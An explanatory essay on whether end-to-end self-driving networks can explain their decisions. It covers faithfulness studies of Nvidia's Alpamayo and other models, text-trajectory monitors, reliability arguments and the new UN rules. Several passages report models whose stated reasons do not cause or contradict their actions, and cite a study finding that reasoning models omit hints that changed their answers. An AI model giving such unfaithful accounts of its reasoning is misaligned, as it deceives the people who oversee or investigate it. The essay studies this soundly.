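A separate network can comment on a decision that the driving network has already made. Jinkyu Kim and colleagues built an early system of this type (*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, 2018). Their driving network computed acceleration and changes of course from dashcam video, and a second network wrote a description of the manoeuvre and a reason for it. For training data, annotators watched about 77 hours of video of people driving and wrote down what each driver was doing and why.

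The second network, which produces the explanations, has no effect on how the car drives. If it received only the video and the car's action, it would have to guess at the reasons for that action, as a passenger might. Kim and colleagues therefore trained it to focus on the parts of the image that the driving network had weighted most heavily. This links each explanation to places in the image but, like a saliency map, does not show what the driving network detected there.

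A single network can also produce both the action and the reason. The network in Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026), *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, processes a dashcam image in shared layers and then splits into two branches. One branch gives probabilities for four actions, such as "stop", and the other for 21 predefined reasons, such as "traffic light is green" or "obstacle: rider". The network outputs every action and reason with a probability above 0.5.

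In earlier networks of this type, the reason branch did not receive the chosen action. Hosseini Azad and colleagues feed the action probabilities into it so that the reason can fit the decision. But the network calculates the action first, so the reason cannot have produced it. The action and the reason may depend on the same evidence through the shared layers, or the "stop" output may depend mainly on a crosswalk and the reason output on a cyclist. The team's main score gives credit when both action and reason match the dataset's labels, which doesn't test whether they depend on the same evidence.

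Nvidia's Alpamayo models write the reasoning behind their driving before they plan a trajectory, as their standard instruction asks (*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, 2026). According to Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the model receives two seconds of video and a record of the car's own motion, then writes a short text, for example that the car is nudging right to avoid construction barriers. Another network, the action expert, starts with random numbers and refines them in a few rounds into accelerations and curves for the next six seconds. The whole process took 99 milliseconds on Nvidia's test hardware, including 70 to write the text.

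In probability terms, the model works like this:

P(reason, trajectory | scene) = P(reason | scene) × P(trajectory | reason, scene)

The vertical bar means "given". The last term includes the scene as well as the reason, so the trajectory can depend on the images directly. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) confirms that the action expert draws on the language model's internal state for the images, the motion history and the instruction, as well as for the written reason. A planner that received only the written reason would drive badly, because a phrase like "Slow for the pedestrian" does not specify how far away the pedestrian is or how the road curves.

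The reasoning seems to improve the driving. In Nvidia's comparison on difficult scenes, a version trained to write reasons had an average error of 0.87 metres, against 0.99 metres for one trained only on trajectories, measured on the best of six predicted trajectories. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the model chose its action. Functional reasoning isn't necessarily faithful, because learning to write about pedestrians might help a network recognise them even if the planner doesn't use the sentence.

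Atakishiyev and colleagues classify natural-language explanations as intrinsic, meaning built into the driving model. This classification fits Alpamayo better than Kim's commentator, but a built-in explanation can also be wrong about why the car braked.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. "Slowing because a pedestrian is about to cross" is plausible whenever the car slows near someone at the kerb, but it is faithful only if the pedestrian contributed to the slowing. A faithful explanation can also sound absurd, for example if the car braked for a bush.

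Training on reasons that people have written rewards plausibility. In the usual method, the quantity to make small is

error = −[log p(word 1) + log p(word 2) + … ]

where p is the probability that the network gave to each word the annotator wrote. The formula contains nothing about why the network itself brakes.

Suppose that whenever an annotator wrote that the car was slowing for a pedestrian, the training clip showed someone standing at a striped crossing. One network has learned to brake for people and another to brake for stripes. Both can learn to assign the same probability to the annotator's sentence, which gives them the same error. If the second network truthfully wrote "slowing because of the stripes", its error would go up, so training would teach it to give the false reason.

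The labels also describe a human driver, not the network. They give an annotator's view of why a person braked, and the network learns to write such explanations about its own driving. Under Nvidia's rules, annotators list possible causes from the two seconds before a decision and then watch the next six seconds to see what the driver did, so they can't cite something that hadn't happened yet. They prefer the immediate cause, so if the car is second in the queue at a red light, the reason is the stopped car ahead. They also leave out background details such as sunny weather. People checked only about a tenth of the labels, and OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5 generated the rest.

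According to *Alpamayo-R1*, labels written under these rules scored more than twice as high for cause and effect as free-form reasons. The labels probably also describe human driving much better. But a network could still brake for the red light and learn to give the stopped car as its reason.

Asking the drivers might not have helped much. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had played a part.

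The shoppers sincerely believed the reasons they gave. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often infer their own reasons from general ideas about what causes such choices, and that an onlooker would use the same ideas. They accepted that people are often right, particularly when the real cause is also the obvious one. A driving model trained on such reasons could make similar errors, giving mostly correct reasons in ordinary traffic but wrong ones when something odd has influenced it, which are the cases an investigator most needs to understand.

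If a driving model writes before it plans, engineers can replay the same moment with different words, which is impossible with a shopper's reasons for a choice.

### Editing the stated reason

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested whether a model's explanations affect its driving. They built about 50,000 examples from the recorded traffic in nuPlan. For each example, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a description of the scene and the path the human driver had taken, and it wrote an explanation of that path. They then trained several versions of open vision-language models, mainly one with seven billion weights, and withheld different information from each version.

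The version that reasoned before planning scored 92.56 out of 100 for its three-second plans, and the version that planned without reasoning scored 92.58. A version with neither reasoning nor camera images scored 92.92. The score fell to 54.56 when the team kept the images and reasoning but removed the text giving the car's speed, past positions and route.

Song and colleagues also replaced the decision in the trained model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and the score barely changed, at 92.39. When they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded path, the model still wrote correct reasoning, but its plan contradicted that reasoning in every sample they inspected. For example, it wrote reasons for turning left but planned a right turn. They conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan.

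That conclusion is well supported for these models. But a car's speed and recent path are already good predictors of where it will be in three seconds, so the reasoning can add little. The camera images made no difference either, but that doesn't show that driving models in general can't use images.

A year later, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four existing models, including two from the Alpamayo family. They replaced each model's text, left the images unchanged and measured how far the trajectory moved. Since any rewording might move it slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. The table gives the average movement in metres for the three models tested on the same recorded drives.

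| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.67 | 0.22 | under 0.01 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Rewrite the decision as a different one | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Negate the decision | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Blank the cameras (no paraphrase subtracted) | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

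AutoVLA's trajectory depended more on whether there was any text than on what the text meant. ORION, the fourth model, showed the same pattern on a different dataset. A passenger who read these models' reasons would learn little about why the car was turning or braking.

Alpamayo-1.5 showed almost the opposite pattern. Deleting its text had no more effect than paraphrasing it, but a false decision in the text moved the trajectory by about half a metre or more. The images probably act as a backup, like Billy's rock in the story of the bottle. Without the text, the action expert can get much the same information from the images, but a false text conflicts with them and changes the trajectory. An engineer who tested only deletion would wrongly conclude that the text had no influence.

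Manalu and colleagues call the connection weak because even the most effective edit had only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since a model without cameras can't detect the road. Whether 0.64 metres is a small effect depends on the decision. It would be a substantial change to a nudge within a lane, but a small one if the edit replaced "stop" with "continue". At 10 m/s, a car that continues travels 60 metres in six seconds, while one that brakes at 2.5 m/s² stops after 20, so the endpoints are 40 metres apart. The most effective edit moved Alpamayo-1.5's endpoint by only 2.1 metres on average across both kinds of scene. When the edit reversed a decision to stop, the images must usually have outweighed the words.

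### Changing the scene

Editing the vehicle's explanation shows whether the explanation affects the trajectory, but it can't reveal a cause the explanation omits. To find omissions, researchers change the input and check whether the stated reason changes with it.

Language models that answer questions often fail such a test. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Foutter and colleagues note that later analyses also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, but that many of the tests are limited in how well they can identify causes. Omitting an influence also doesn't prove that the rest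 of the reasoning is false.

Manalu and colleagues erased from the images the objects that driving models had given as their reasons: 157 named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. They used editing software that also removes shadows and reflections, and checked the results by hand. The models' new texts did not mention the erased objects as present, which is good evidence that the models base their reasons on the images.

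The trajectories didn't always match the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's written plan was to nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of the lane. With the truck erased, the written plan changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed about the same.

Words and trajectories can also disagree in unedited scenes. When AutoVLA's text specified left or right, its trajectory ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset and 66 of 74 in another. The trajectory matched the text in only 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about as often as expected by chance.

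The Alpamayo result may overstate the mismatch. Nvidia's labels define a nudge within the lane as a temporary shift, so a car could go left around a van, return to the middle and end up slightly to the right of where it began. On a bend, the endpoint may reflect the road's curve rather than the nudge. A fairer test would compare each trajectory with the centre of the lane as the car passes the obstacle.

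Foutter and colleagues added hazards instead of removing objects, using an image generator to put fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 recorded scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the hazard in its reasoning in 16.9 per cent of cases and in its trajectory in 15.4 per cent. It responded in both and correctly connected the two in only 4.6 per cent, or about three scenes. In one case, the model wrote that it would yield to a cyclist but planned to steer without slowing down. None of the models had trained on artificial images, so these low figures may be a poor guide to how they respond to real hazards, but the model's words and trajectory still clearly contradicted each other in the cyclist case.

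In *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor data and found that the trajectory changed 5.3 times as much when the written reason also changed. A changed reason is therefore a useful warning sign, but the result doesn't show that the reason affects the trajectory, because the disturbance could have changed each separately. For example, if fog hides a pedestrian, the model may neither mention her nor brake, even if its planner never uses the written reason.

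### Rewarding agreement

Developers can respond that training should reward a match between words and actions. Nvidia did this with reinforcement learning after Alpamayo-R1 had learned to imitate the labelled reasons. A program converts each trajectory into simple actions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and compares them with the behaviour described in the text. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise. Another reward depends on how closely the reasoning matches the label, as graded by a large reasoning model from 0 to 5. Nvidia measured the effects on a small version with half a billion weights:

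| Training | Reasoning grade | Agreement | Trajectory error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Rewards for reasoning, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When Nvidia rewarded only the reasoning, the sentences came closer to the labels but matched the driving less often. Rewarding agreement between the sentences and the driving reversed this and also made the trajectories more accurate. The improvement is worthwhile because a passenger should at least be able to trust that a car will slow down when its screen displays "slowing".

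However, Nvidia's agreement check tests only whether the explanation matches the manoeuvre, not whether it gives the right cause. If the car brakes, both "slowing for the pedestrian" and "slowing for the red light" pass. The reward for reasoning does depend on the stated causes, but they are compared with an annotator's account of a human driver. A network that brakes because of stripes but writes about pedestrians could therefore get the top score on both.

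Agreement between the explanation and the action also doesn't show which one influenced the other. The network might in effect determine the braking before it writes the first word, then produce a reason to match. Foutter and colleagues argue formally that each step of the reasoning must be consistent with the next if the words control the action, but that a perfectly consistent model can still calculate its action without using the words.

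Editing the text gives better evidence about this, and it partly supports the developers. Manalu and colleagues tested a version of Alpamayo-R1 that had received no reinforcement learning, and Alpamayo-1.5, which has the same architecture but had received it. Negating the decision in the text moved the trajectory by 0.10 metres in Alpamayo-R1 and 0.60 metres in Alpamayo-1.5, so reinforcement learning probably increased the effect of the words on the trajectory. But the share of trajectories that ended on the stated side was no higher in Alpamayo-1.5. Foutter and colleagues also compared 200 pairs of Alpamayo outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, and found that trajectories often improved while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

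Foutter and colleagues tried a stricter reward. Their critic, Pinocchio, makes five checks, including whether the description fits the scene, whether it supports the justification and whether the trajectory matches the justification. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, a model trained only for accurate trajectories passed all five checks 43.4 per cent of the time. With Pinocchio's reward, this rose to 61.4 per cent, while the average trajectory error grew slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. Google's Gemini model supplied the judgments that trained the critic and also scored the final test, so part of the gain may come from learning to match Gemini's judgments. In the test with artificial hazards, the model trained with Pinocchio responded correctly in both words and trajectory in about five scenes, compared with three for Alpamayo.

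Detecting a mismatch between the text and the planned trajectory can be useful, even if a match proves little. *Drive the Thoughts* examines a monitor that compares the two while the car is driving. The comparison is difficult because the text refers to lanes and other road users, while the trajectory is a list of positions. Checking "nudge left", for example, requires information about which way the road bends. The monitor could flag a model that wrote that it would yield to a cyclist and then planned no braking. It would not detect a false reason for an action that matched the text, as when a model braked because of the stripes on the road but wrote that it was braking for the pedestrian.

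## Whether a safety-critical system must be explainable

Explanations are clearly useful to engineers and crash investigators. A stronger claim is that a safety-critical system must be explainable, so that a company should keep an opaque driving model off the road even if it does well in tests. The usual argument for this claim has three premises:

1. Tests cover only a finite sample of the situations a system will meet.
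2. To be confident about situations outside the sample, engineers must know why the system acts as it does.
3. An opaque part doesn't show them why.

Engineers can't fully assure a system that relies on an opaque part. To assure a system is to show, with evidence, that it is safe enough before anyone's life depends on it.

Atakishiyev and colleagues take a similar view of end-to-end driving. They cite four safety problems that Rick Salay and colleagues identified in machine learning for cars. Two training runs on the same data may produce different models, the data may leave out dangerous situations, the measured error rate may be unreliable, and people can't interpret the model. Making the model interpretable would help with the other three problems. A reader who can follow a model, as with the small decision tree, may notice what its training data left out. People with full access to the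 weights still need explanations. Zednik notes that developers are often the first to ask for them, partly to show that a system does what it should.

### How much a test record can show

Tests cover only a finite sample, but engineers can still learn a lot from it about untested cases. A pollster who questions 1,000 randomly chosen voters learns something about millions of others without knowing why any of them vote as they do. If a car's test miles are a random sample of the miles it will drive later, engineers can estimate its crash rate in the same way. However, fatal crashes are so rare that estimating their rate requires an enormous sample.

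Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how enormous in 2016. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles at the time. If a car's true rate is r deaths per mile, the probability of driving n miles without a death is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers, n must be large enough that a car with the human rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record:

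n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same calculation for injuries gives only about 4 million miles.

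Aviation regulators expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years. No test programme can show this directly, which is one reason aviation relies so heavily on evidence about how engineers wrote and checked the code.

Robotaxis have now driven far enough for some of these calculations to be useful. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The robotaxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo later reported a similar reduction in serious crashes over 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

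This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers would on the same kind of roads, but Waymo's own staff did the analysis and had to estimate how many minor human crashes go unreported. The miles also come from a few cities, mostly with mild weather. And 127 million miles is too few to tell us much about deaths. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect an average of 1.4 deaths over that distance, with a one in four chance of none.

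A good overall crash rate can also hide a specific fault. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times. This is dangerous, but it adds nothing to the injury statistics if the car doesn't hit anyone. According to the district, five of the incidents happened after Waymo had changed the software to prevent them. Waymo issued a software recall that December.

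### Retraining and old evidence

Test miles are evidence about the version of the software that drove them. When programmers change a line of code, they can often work out which other parts depend on it and retest those, though Toyota's throttle software was an exception. Retraining a network may change every weight slightly, and nearly every output depends on nearly every weight, so engineers can't easily tell which behaviour has stayed the same.

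Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles in a year without a death, but the company retrains the model every month. Each version has driven about 23 million miles. That record alone shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that a version causes fewer than about 13 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit twelve times the human rate.

Discarding all the old evidence after each update would be too strict, because the new version usually resembles the old one and engineers can run it on old recordings, as Uber did after the crash in Tempe. But anyone who counts the old version's miles as evidence needs a reason to think the new version is no worse in the situations that matter. Explanations could provide that reason. If engineers knew that the old version braked for cyclists because it detected people on bicycles, they could check whether the new version brakes for the same reason.

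GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes documents from the UN's meetings on vehicle rules, summarises a paper on AI in automotive safety systems. According to the paper, regulated systems don't learn on the road, and retraining produces a new version that must be verified, validated and assessed again. Under earlier draft UN guidance, also indexed by the site, AI updates may not significantly change a certified function unless certification resumes.

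### Trusting what works

Prominent critics reject the premise that confidence in a system requires knowing why it acts as it does. Alex John London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, argued against it in 2019 with examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. London argues that doctors can also justifiably use an opaque AI system if careful studies show that it is accurate at a particular task and they use it only for that task.

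London also points out that medical theories about causes are often wrong. Before a trial in the late 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which increase the risk of death. The reasoning was plausible, but the trial found that more patients died with the drugs than without them. An engineer with a convincing but mistaken account of a driving model could make the same sort of error.

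In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a computer's results if the process that produces them is reliable, even if nobody can follow the process. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, checks that different models agree, the history of successes and failures with similar methods, and expert knowledge.

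*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) quotes a later paper by Durán and Karin Jongsma, which describes a reliable process as one "that yields, most of the time, trustworthy results". Most of the time isn't enough for a car, because a model that responds correctly to 99.9 per cent of cyclists fails with one in a thousand, and a large fleet may pass thousands in a day. A reliabilist can demand a higher standard, but then has to find evidence that a system meets it, which again raises the problem of the 275 million miles.

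Doboszewski and Elder defend a more cautious version. Astronomers make pictures of black holes by combining signals from radio telescopes around the world. The signals are so sparse that many very different pictures would fit them, so software has to fill in the rest using assumptions. Neural networks could speed this up, which would help because the data arrive faster than astronomers can analyse them. A picture published in 2024, for example, used observations from 2018. Doboszewski and Elder think that astronomers can trust an opaque network for this if they check its results independently with other methods, and that there is then little need to make it explainable. They suggest that if this works for black holes, it should plausibly work in many easier cases.

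Although a car is more accessible than a black hole, its decisions are harder to check independently on the road, because astronomers can spend months comparing methods before they publish a picture, while a car has to act within a fraction of a second. A separate collision check, as in Zoox's design, helps, but it can fail in the same fog as the main system. Engineers can check afterwards whether there really was a cyclist, so they can measure reliability well for the conditions in which the car has driven.

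A system that is reliable in some conditions may not be reliable in others. Motional's test car always stopped for the cyclist, but only because of its backup, so its record didn't show what the planner would do alone. The critics are right that people can trust a system they don't understand when conditions stay much the same, but past results become a weaker guide when conditions change, and it becomes more valuable to know what the system responds to.

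### Proving what a network will do

Mathematicians can sometimes prove what an opaque network will do in every situation of a certain kind, even though the network doesn't show why it acts. The small braking network described earlier, for example, calculates h₁ = 3v + d and h₂ = v + 2d, where v is the closing speed in tens of metres per second and d is the gap in tens of metres. It brakes if h₁ − h₂ is greater than zero. Suppose engineers want to prove that it brakes whenever the closing speed is between 10 and 30 m/s and the gap is at most 10 metres. Then v lies between 1 and 3, and d between 0 and 1.

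A fast method calculates the range of each unit separately. h₁ is at least 3 and h₂ is at most 5, so h₁ − h₂ is at least −2. A value below zero would mean that the car doesn't brake, so this bound doesn't prove that it always does. The estimate is too pessimistic because it combines the lowest speed for one unit with the highest speed for the other. Dividing the speeds into five equal ranges and the gaps into two gives ten smaller cases. In the least favourable case, v is between 1 and 1.4 and d is between 0.5 and 1, so h₁ is at least 3.5, h₂ is at most 3.4, and the difference is at least 0.1. The other nine cases give higher values. The network therefore brakes for all of the infinitely many combinations in the range, and the proof doesn't depend on what h₁ or h₂ means.

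Guy Katz and colleagues did something similar with real networks in 2017. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, originally looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the table. Each takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each network has 300 units that replace negative values with zero, enough for 2 × 10⁹⁰ on/off patterns.

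The units of a neural network can be on or off in more combinations than any computer could check. Katz's program, Reluplex, searches for an input that would break a stated property. It decides whether a unit is on or off only when the search requires it, and many units never need a decision. If the search shows that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the range.

One property was that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks on which the team tested it. It found a counterexample to another property. When the aircraft were far apart in height and the previous advice was a weak left turn, one network was supposed to repeat that advice or report no conflict, but for at least one input it did neither. The engineers learned this without finding out what any of the 300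 units represented.

Such proofs are a good answer to the claim that nobody can be confident about how an opaque part will behave outside the tested sample, but they currently cover only a small part of what a driving system does. Later programs can handle networks with millions of weights, but for large image networks they mostly prove that very small changes to the pixels of one image won't change the answer.

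Faster computers alone wouldn't close this gap. Katz and colleagues could define their properties mathematically because the inputs were named quantities, such as distance and angle. To prove that a camera-based model brakes for every cyclist within 15 metres, someone would have to define mathematically which possible images show such a cyclist. If engineers could write that definition, they would hardly need a trained network to find cyclists. Proofs are therefore more promising for a planner that receives a list of objects than for perception or a purely end-to-end model.

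A property proved about a network may also fail to hold when the network runs on the car's computer. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that rounding errors can make a network violate a property that a verifier has supposedly proved.

### Using a readable model instead

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that explaining black boxes is often the wrong goal, and argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should instead use models that are interpretable from the start. She says a separate explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. Even if an explanation agrees with a driving model 99 per cent of the time, the crash under investigation may be among the 1 per cent of cases where they disagree.

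Rudin also rejects the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A program she helped develop produced a model that predicts arrest within two years if the defendant is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- of any age with more than three.

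This model was about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin expects such results to be common because, when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

Engineers who build driving systems tend to expect the opposite. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a general belief that modular systems are easier to explain but end-to-end models may perform better. The evidence differs between planning and perception. A planner works with named quantities, the kind of data for which Rudin's argument is strongest. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored slightly higher in simulation than the later trained planner that Look lists. In perception, no readable model performs nearly as well as a neural network. Rudin has worked on image networks that justify a label by comparing parts of the image with parts of training images, but a person still can't read how the network measures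 the similarity.

Building named concepts into a model, as CW-Net does, doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either, because of concept leakage. For driving, Rudin's argument therefore supports a policy that engineers should write or train a readable planner wherever it drives about as well as an opaque one, and give a good reason when they don't.

### Are human drivers any more transparent?

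Human drivers can get a licence without explaining how their brains produce decisions. In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics of opaque AI apply a double standard. People explain their decisions by citing beliefs and goals, such as "I thought she was going to cross", rather than describing what happened in their brains. Experiments like the one with the stockings show that even the reasons they give can be wrong. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that it would be unfair to demand much more detail from a machine, and that explanations of its decisions should usually be of the same kind as people's.

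This is a good reply to anyone who insists on a complete account of a network's weights, but it works less well against the argument about testing. A driving test lasts less than an hour and covers a tiny sample of situations, yet examiners reasonably trust the result because they know a great deal about how people behave in general. For example, someone who stops for a cyclist in a yellow jacket will also stop for one in a dark coat, if she can see him. No one can assume this about a neural network, so a short test reveals much less about it.

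Scale also matters, because cars with the same weights share the same faults, whereas one person's odd habit affects one car. A model that mistakes a certain shop sign for a pedestrian may do so in every city where the sign appears. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites an estimate that private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh have also defended a double standard, under which people may sometimes need to know how a machine's design produces its decisions, even though they don't ask this about a person.

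In some ways machines are easier to examine than people. Engineers can show a driving model the same moment a thousand times with small changes and record what it does, which is impossible with a human witness. Holding machines to a different standard from people is reasonable if the standard makes use of such tests, for example by requiring companies to keep the recordings and run the tests after a crash. A rule that kept a car off the road only because it is opaque would be much harder to justify, if good evidence showed that the car killed fewer people than human drivers do.

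### From requirement to code

Older safety standards require something close to explainability, though they don't use the word "explainable". Part 6 of ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, organises software development as a V. Engineers work down one side from safety requirements to a design and then to code, and up the other side through tests of each level. DO-178C, the equivalent for aircraft software, requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to a requirement. Developers must remove or justify any code that serves no requirement.

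For the most critical aircraft software, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose the corrected two-second rule makes the car brake if the time to contact is under 2 seconds and the gap is shrinking. Three tests are enough. The car should brake when both conditions are true, and it should not brake when only the first is false or when only the second is false.

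Trained components don't fit this process. Developers can't break down a requirement such as "detect cyclists" into smaller requirements for individual weights, because they use training when they can't write the rule themselves. Testing the code also becomes almost meaningless, because the short program that runs a network may execute every line on a single image. One test could therefore achieve full coverage without showing how the network will handle the next image.

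Newer documents therefore focus less on the code and more on the data and the training process. ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the trained part and its data, look for weaknesses, and present an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard. It includes explainability among the properties that may matter for safety, but doesn't make it a general condition of approval.

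The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for a similar approach. Under its March 2024 guidance, developers define the conditions in which a model will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test how well the trained model performs on new cases. EASA goes further than the car standards on explanation. Developers should identify which outputs need explaining, explain them clearly to the pilot or other user, and record enough data to explain the system's behaviour after a flight. This guidance isn't binding. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

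### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved rules for fully automated driving that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations of their kind. The rules have two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for members of a 1958 agreement, under which countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition, including the United States, Canada and China.

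Neither version automatically binds every country. According to the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object, so it can't take effect before late January 2027. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that under the 1998 agreement, each country runs its own process for adopting the rules. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its own regulations.

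Both versions rely on a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirm that the rules depend more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests. The EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, also combine performance requirements and tests with documentation from the manufacturer.

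The performance requirements describe outcomes. In the draft that Sidley summarises, one requirement is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The requirements set no numerical limits, and manufacturers can use any technology, including an end-to-end network. An authority could still reject a safety case if it found the evidence about an opaque model too weak, so explanations may help a company win approval even where nobody demands them.

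Neither NHTSA's outline of the draft nor Sidley's summary includes a duty to explain individual driving decisions. The nearest equivalents are requirements to investigate and report safety-relevant events and to record data about them. The manufacturer must provide the data in standard formats, with information on how to interpret the data. This would fill part of the gap in recording that the NTSB complained about, at least in countries that adopt the rules, but the records may not show why a car acted as it did.

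Other laws don't add such a duty for cars. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions, for example about jobs or credit, but leaves vehicle safety to separate legislation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published a mandatory standard for automated driving on 30 July 2026, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027. The GlobalAutoRegs summary mostly covers what the car must do when it can't continue safely, such as stopping at the roadside and switching on the hazard lights. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments on new voluntary guidance until July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible topics for it, including safety cases and data recording, but none specifically about explaining a decision.

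The UN rules may change on this point. In October 2026, Japan submitted a paper on end-to-end driving systems to the working group responsible for the rules. The paper raises three concerns about black boxes: people have limited insight into how the systems make decisions, their behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the root cause of a crash. Japan proposes that the group first identify the main problems, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the safety-case provisions are on the agenda for the group's next meeting, scheduled for December in The Hague.
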